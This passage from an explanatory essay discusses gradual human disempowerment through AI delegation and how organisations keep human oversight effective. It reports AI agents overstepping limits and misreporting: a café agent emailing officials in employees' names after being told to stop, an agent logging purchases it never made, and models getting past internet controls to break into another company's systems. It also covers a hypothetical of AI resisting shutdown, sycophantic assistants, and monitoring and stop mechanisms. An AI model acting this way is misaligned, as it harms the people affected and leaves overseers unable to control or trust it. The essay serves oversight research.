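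Recent lawmaking gives Jedlička some support. Wyoming and California have limited what companies may leave to software alone, and Argentina's government gave in to pressure to require a responsible person. But Britain has relaxed its limits on automated decisions and the EU has postponed some of its rules, so opposition has so far changed the details of delegation more than the overall trend toward it.

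Opposition could also come too late. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". In his scenario, AI systems would be doing nearly all the work in the world, would not want the change undone, and together could prevent it. The argument assumes that the systems would object to being replaced or switched off and would act on that objection.

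*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a route that does not need this assumption. In this route, institutions treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions, and eventually they keep their votes and formal authority but have no power. The drop in doctors' detection rates after Polish clinics introduced AI is weak evidence for the loss of skill. The final step, where recovery becomes impossible, is much less certain, because people can relearn a skill if they have a reason to.

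*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two questions that are often conflated: how much influence people have at a given time, and how likely they are to lose it for good. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose influence and have no realistic prospect of ever restoring it. A company that has dismissed its purchasing staff has lost some control, but it can hire new buyers within months. That would be much harder if nobody had trained as a buyer for twenty years and all of the company's rivals still used software. Nearly all of today's examples are reversible losses, so they are evidence that influence can shrink, but not that the loss would be permanent.

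### Would power vanish or concentrate?

The main rival prediction is that AI will concentrate power among a few people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could do their work instead. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

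The second premise of gradual disempowerment starts from the fact that institutions need people's cooperation. The same fact can lead to a different conclusion about who gains when that need disappears. A chief executive today depends on managers who may refuse an improper order or carry it out slowly. The experiment by Köbis and colleagues suggests that software is less likely to refuse, so replacing middle managers with obedient software would probably increase the real authority of whoever instructs it.

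Davidson finds it hard to see how the people at the very top would lose out. Perhaps dozens of people control the few leading AI companies and powerful states. They face the same rivals repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, as it does for Alder and Birch. They could also ask a truthful AI where their decisions were leading. Davidson guesses that a future in which AI does what people intend and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with unintended goals.

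Kulveit replied that this misdescribes how large organizations work. He argued that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it, and that institutions will want AI that serves them. A government's AI systems might serve the state itself, in which case officials would merely approve what the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and both citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asked why the officials would not see this coming and change the systems' goals.

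Company law gives some support to both Kulveit's description and Davidson's prediction. Directors owe their duties to the company, so software that a board chose in line with those duties would serve the company rather than the individual directors. The board could dismiss a chief executive who slowed the software down for personal reasons. This fits Kulveit's description, at least for companies with many small shareholders. But a founder who holds most of the votes can replace the board and have the software's instructions rewritten, so Davidson's prediction seems more likely in such a company.

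The disagreement continues even if everyone has an AI system that faithfully represents them. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors wrote that such representatives would not necessarily solve important collective action problems. In the example of the two parcel companies, Alder's software could serve Alder perfectly and would still advise dropping review. But it might also propose an agreement with Birch, and good AI advisers could make such agreements easier to reach and monitor.

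Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI developers, and hundreds of companies adapt the developers' systems. Customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them, and the people who could stop the process are too numerous and too hostile to one another to agree. Davidson found this case more convincing than expected, but still thought the process was unlikely to go as far as the scenario requires.

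One outcome could also lead to the other. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that somebody who seized power with AI would have to trust the AI systems, because few humans would be left to keep them in check. That would make it easier for systems with goals of their own to take over afterwards. A chief executive who replaced every manager with software would be in a similar position on a smaller scale, with more authority than before but fewer people who could report that the software was doing something other than what the executive wanted.

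### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Few studies measure disempowerment directly, and the largest measures it in individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their values.

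The most common severe cases, those with potential to distort users' beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, the assistant agreed with users who believed they were victims of a conspiracy. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

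Two findings fit the idea that people may give up control willingly. Users gave a thumbs-up to the moderate and severe cases more often than to conversations in general. Such cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among the conversations that users submitted with feedback. Sharma and colleagues could not establish the cause of the rise, which might be a change in who submits feedback.

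The study provides little evidence about companies. It covers consumer accounts, and for privacy reasons the researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not follow a decision through an organization. Their definition of disempowerment also depends on a person's own beliefs and values. If Dana's supervisor knows he is confirming forty dismissals without reading them and considers that reasonable, he would not count as disempowered, even though the software has taken over most of his real authority.

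Another difference is loss of skill, which Sharma and colleagues do not treat as disempowering in itself. They give the example of someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars. That is reasonable for an individual, but for a company, losing the people who know how to do the work is one of the main reasons delegation is hard to reverse.

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both the study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the study suggests, but does not test, a link between the two levels. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI assistants will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams win, and their work reflects values that their human members don't really hold, important decisions could gradually stop reflecting what people want while humans still have the jobs.

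The two levels would coincide if the individual were a chief executive. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person advised by an AI system that cannot act by itself. The system gains control as fast as the person stops second-guessing it, and its earlier advice influences how fast that happens. A test before release might show that no single answer could do much harm, but it would miss the problem, because any answer can do more harm as the person checks less. A board that approved an AI adviser for its chief executive based on such a test could find a year later that the adviser was in effect running the company.

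## Keeping human oversight effective inside organizations

A board that finds an AI adviser effectively running its company still has the right to switch it off. It can use that right only if the company has prepared, such as by limiting what the software can do alone and keeping staff who can take over its work. Most of these precautions are older than AI, because companies have always needed to control employees who handle money or know more than their superiors. Human oversight laws and directors' duty to supervise require some of them, but companies decide most of the details.

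### Limits and approvals

The simplest measure is to limit an agent's purchases. The furniture maker whose board let an AI agent place orders of up to $50,000 could close the gap in its resolution by adding a weekly total, and could also list the suppliers the agent may use. The limit should be in the payment system, where the agent cannot change it. An instruction is weaker. Andon Labs told Mona, its café agent, to stop writing to officials in an employee's name, and Mona later did it again in another employee's name. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, could not pay suppliers at all, so even its worst purchasing ideas cost nothing unless a human agreed to them.

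Mona's emails cost no money, so a spending cap would not have caught them. A company also needs to list actions the agent may not take, such as hiring or signing a lease. Limits can also weaken over time. If the operations chief raises the cap whenever an urgent order exceeds it, the agent's orders will soon determine the cap.

A company can require a person's approval for decisions that are hard to undo, such as a dismissal or a payment to a new supplier. This saves the reviewer's attention for the cases that need it most, but only if there are few enough to check properly. Suppose a manager has five hours a week for approvals and a proper check takes 15 minutes. The manager can check 20 cases a week. If an AI agent sends 200, each gets 90 seconds, and the company should either hire more reviewers or acknowledge that it is not properly reviewing most of them.

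It can also be hard to say which decisions are irreversible. Cutting a cashier's shifts by two hours is easy to undo, but ten such cuts may make her leave. A rule that covers only dismissals would miss this, so the company would also need a threshold for cumulative changes.

### Separation of duties and a named person

Accountants have long insisted that the employee who chooses a supplier should not also approve the payment and keep the books, so that a fraud or mistake has to get past someone else. The same rule suits AI agents, but two agents running on the same model are closer to one employee checking their own work than to two employees. Claudius's AI supervisor, for example, ran on the same model as Claudius and was just as generous to customers. Using a different model may help somewhat, and a human in the accounts department or a fixed rule in the payment system probably helps more.

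Each agent also needs one named person who answers for what it does. Otherwise, the purchasing team may assume the IT department is watching the agent, while the IT department assumes purchasing is. The arrangement fails if the named person cannot change the agent's settings or switch it off, since the company then has somebody to blame but no additional control. It also fails when that person leaves, so a sensible rule would suspend the agent until somebody else accepts responsibility for it.

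### Records and a way to stop

A useful record shows what the agent did, what information it had, who approved the decision and whether that person changed anything. At least part of the record should come from a source other than the agent. Vendo, the agent that *Fortune*'s journalists tested, recorded purchases it had never made. Anyone relying on its log would have believed the purchases were real, but supplier invoices and bank statements would have shown the mistake. Records are also of little use unless somebody reads a sample of them.

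The right to switch an agent off is of little use if the business cannot run without it. The furniture maker could test this by running its purchasing without the agent for two days every quarter. If orders stop because no one remembers which mill supplies the oak, the directors will have learned, with little harm done, that their power to withdraw the agent is mostly theoretical. The drill should also time how long the company takes to notice a problem, to decide to act, to stop the agent and to get the work going again, though many companies would probably test only the stop button.

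### Worker representation

Workers often notice mistakes that a reviewer at headquarters cannot see. The baristas in Stockholm knew the café had no stove when Mona ordered 120 eggs, and Dana, the packer facing dismissal, knew she had been ill. But one worker who complains about a program has little power and may not know colleagues have the same problem.

In Germany, where employees have elected a works council, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor their behavior or performance. The employer must also consult the council before every dismissal, and a dismissal without that consultation is void. If the council has to assess an AI system, it can bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

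A works council in Dana's warehouse could ask her what had happened, and it could notice that the program kept selecting people who had been ill. However, the council can object to an ordinary dismissal but cannot prevent it, and most German workplaces do not have a council. A council that receives forty dismissals on a Friday may also review them no better than the supervisor does.

### Override rates and time per case

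An outsider cannot tell from a signature whether anyone reviewed a decision, but the company can measure whether review is happening. The easiest measure is the override rate, the share of the software's decisions that reviewers change. A rate near zero is a warning sign that reviewers may be approving decisions without examining them, though it could also mean that the software makes good decisions.

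A second opinion can show whether a supervisor rarely overrules a program because its recommendations are good or because the supervisor barely reviews them. Suppose Dana's supervisor overrules the program in 1 of 200 cases. The company gives the same 200 files to an experienced manager from another site, without showing that manager what the program recommended. If the second manager disagrees with the program in 20 cases, the supervisor is probably not reviewing much. If the second manager disagrees in only two or three, the supervisor's low override rate is mostly due to the program's good recommendations.

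Time per case is also easy to record. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each rejection, too little time to read a case. A supervisor who confirms forty dismissals in ten minutes spends 15 seconds on each, enough to read a name and a score. But a long review time is weak evidence of careful review, because a reviewer who knows about the measurement can leave a file open without reading it.

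### Planted errors

A more direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security already does this with software that adds pictures of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. In the warehouse, the company could add a packer whose low rate came from days on approved leave to the dismissals the supervisor reviews, and withhold the letter if the supervisor confirms her dismissal.

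The result depends heavily on the number of tests. Suppose a reviewer misses a share *p* of all errors. The chance of catching every one of *n* planted errors is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

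| Planted errors, all caught | Estimate from 3/*n* | Exact upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

A reviewer with a perfect score on ten tests could still miss a quarter of all errors. After 300 tests without a miss, the company can reasonably conclude that the miss rate is at most about 1%, because a reviewer with a higher rate would get through all 300 less than 5% of the time. A single miss in 300 raises that upper bound to about 1.6%.

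Few supervisors see enough cases for this. If Dana's supervisor reviews forty cases a week and one in twenty is a test, he gets two tests a week and needs almost three years to reach 300. The company can combine the results of many supervisors, but the bound then applies only to their average. One careless supervisor out of ten could miss 10% of errors while the average stayed at 1%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the reviewer is equally likely to miss each error. This would be false if he reads carefully in the morning but confirms everything in the afternoon. It further assumes that he doesn't recognize the tests and isn't more alert because of them. The result becomes outdated when the software, workload or staff changes.

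The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the planted errors resemble the real ones, because a company can plant only errors it has thought of. The records show approved leave but not Dana's illness, so a supervisor who reads every record carefully could catch all 300 planted errors and still dismiss everyone in Dana's position.

A company that tests reviewers by planting errors also has to count the correct decisions they reject, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. In many workplaces, a few dozen tests would probably be enough to show a problem. The radiologists who were given wrong suggestions in the study by Dratsch and colleagues would probably have failed within the first few images.

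### How ordinary firms supervise AI agents

Little good evidence exists on how ordinary firms supervise AI agents, and much of the available evidence comes from companies that sell agents or tools for controlling them. Most managers in the OECD's survey reported at least one safeguard, but the survey did not test these safeguards and covered many tools much simpler than agents.

The *Harvard Business Review* published a study of more than 1,200 managers and executives. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026), 31% of them said their company describes AI as a teammate or employee, and nearly a quarter said AI agents appear on its organization chart.

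The researchers, led by Emma Wiles of Boston University with colleagues from the consulting firm BCG, also ran an experiment that resembles a planted-error test. They gave HR and finance managers identical documents, attributed to an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee. Among managers whose companies already put agents on the organization chart, those who believed an AI employee had done the work caught 16% fewer errors than those who believed a tool had. Managers who reviewed the AI employee's work were also 44% more likely to send it to someone else for another check.

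PYMNTS attributes the result to a shift in responsibility. Wiles compared the agent to a spreadsheet, whose mistakes feel like the user's own until the user gives it a human name, such as Steve. This fits the case for naming a responsible person, and it suggests that giving the agent a name and a job title weakens that person's sense of responsibility. Sending work on for another check helps only if the next reviewer doesn't also pass it on.

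### How OpenAI reviews and stops its models

AI developers publish far more about their internal controls than most companies do. They also have more to control, because their staff build new models with the help of agents, some of which have not yet passed the checks that precede a public release. In July 2026, during an internal security evaluation, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes the controls it has strengthened since then.

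OpenAI divides a model's development and release into three stages, which are research, use by its own staff and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The move to staff use matters most for managerial authority, because the model can then reach the company's source code and internal messages. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

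Some evidence suggests that these reviews are more than a formality. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. One well-known refusal is weaker evidence than an override rate, but most companies cannot point to even that. The tests behind the reviews can still miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited staff use in ways the existing tests had not captured. The company withdrew access, wrote new tests and gave users more control before restoring it.

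OpenAI built a central system that tracks all the jobs its research models are running. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself breaks down. This is a sensible default because the models could otherwise keep working unsupervised. Researchers also do not have to build a stop into each of their own programs.

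Deciding to stop an AI system can take much longer than stopping it. On September 20, a research model gained limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began looking at it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster shutdown mechanism would have helped only if the mechanism caused the delay. If staff spent most of that time working out what had happened, the company needed a rule about what the model could do while they investigated.

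OpenAI has described such a rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in that time. The September job ran much longer than that. Under this rule, the software stops if a reviewer is too busy to act, whereas Dana's dismissal goes ahead unless her supervisor intervenes.

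Effective human oversight depends on seeing what a model is doing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any training run of this type at the frontier. Ideally the documents would be as thorough as aviation safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

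### What outside reviewers could see

The checks described so far are ones a company runs on itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from AI automating research was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

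METR had less information for an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied entirely on Anthropic's own report about the danger of models acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out such behavior. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but did neither. An auditor who sees only the company's account is in much the same position as a board whose only information comes from management.

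Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

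The public still cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. This is better than a review the company can veto, but readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

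OpenAI's arrangement looks narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and on November 16 the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

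If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees who have bad news. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Any employee can also propose that OpenAI disclose an incident publicly, but OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

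### The promises due by January 2027

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced deadlines for six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each promised to have its own safety monitoring team and an outside auditor in place by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By the same date, they are to announce how they will introduce internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

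These promises cover several measures that an ordinary company would need, including separate reviewers and a report to the board. But they remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and then letting the auditor see very little.

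The auditors could still ease the competitive pressure to drop human review. Alder and Birch, the two parcel companies in the earlier example, could each keep human review without fear of falling behind if each could see that the other was keeping it too. An auditor with real access could confirm this without revealing trade secrets, as long as it can publish a verdict that the audited company does not control.

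### What oversight costs

OpenAI estimated that its monitoring costs about 20% as much as the computing it monitors. The company told reporters that it would not pass this cost on to customers.

The delays may cost more. In the summer, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest model for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It accepts that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases. Such pauses will be expensive for a developer that expects its rivals to release a better model within weeks, and the company that pauses bears the cost.

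In an ordinary firm, the main cost of human review is staff time. Suppose that each review costs $20, the software is wrong in 1% of cases, and reviewers catch 80% of its errors. Reviewing 1,000 decisions then costs $20,000 and catches eight of the ten errors, or $2,500 per error caught. That is worth paying to prevent a wrongful dismissal or a mistaken $80,000 order of oak, but not a mistaken order for a box of rubber gloves.

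Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly reverse 1% of the 990 sound decisions, they add about ten errors while removing eight. The company has then paid $20,000 for slightly worse decisions, unless the errors removed do more harm than those added, as they usually do for dismissals. If the warehouse wrongly keeps a slow packer, it has a few weeks of low output and the supervisor can correct the mistake next month, but a packer who is wrongly dismissed may never get her job back.

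### Decisions better left to software

These figures support the argument that some decisions are better left to software. The best candidates are frequent, cheap, easy to reverse and quick to show results, such as a supermarket's milk orders. Speed can also matter more than a second opinion. Crisis Text Line's software gets help to high-risk people sooner, and having a person check each message's place in the queue would lose some of that time.

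Stopping a dangerous process may be another decision that can be left to software. OpenAI's system now automatically pauses a research job if the model reaches the internet, and people then decide whether the job can resume. This strengthens human control because an unnecessary pause wastes some computing time, but waiting too long to pause could do much more harm.

The argument is weaker when the only evidence for the software is good average performance. An average can hide rare large losses, and it may come from a version the supplier has since replaced. People affected by a decision may also have a right to be heard, however accurate the software is.

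A company that stops reviewing each case can still check a random sample, and it can have people decide a small share of cases without seeing the software's answer. If the furniture maker's buyers handled one order in twenty by themselves, the company could regularly compare the agent's decisions with theirs. The buyers would also stay in practice, in case the directors ever wanted to take purchasing back from the agent.
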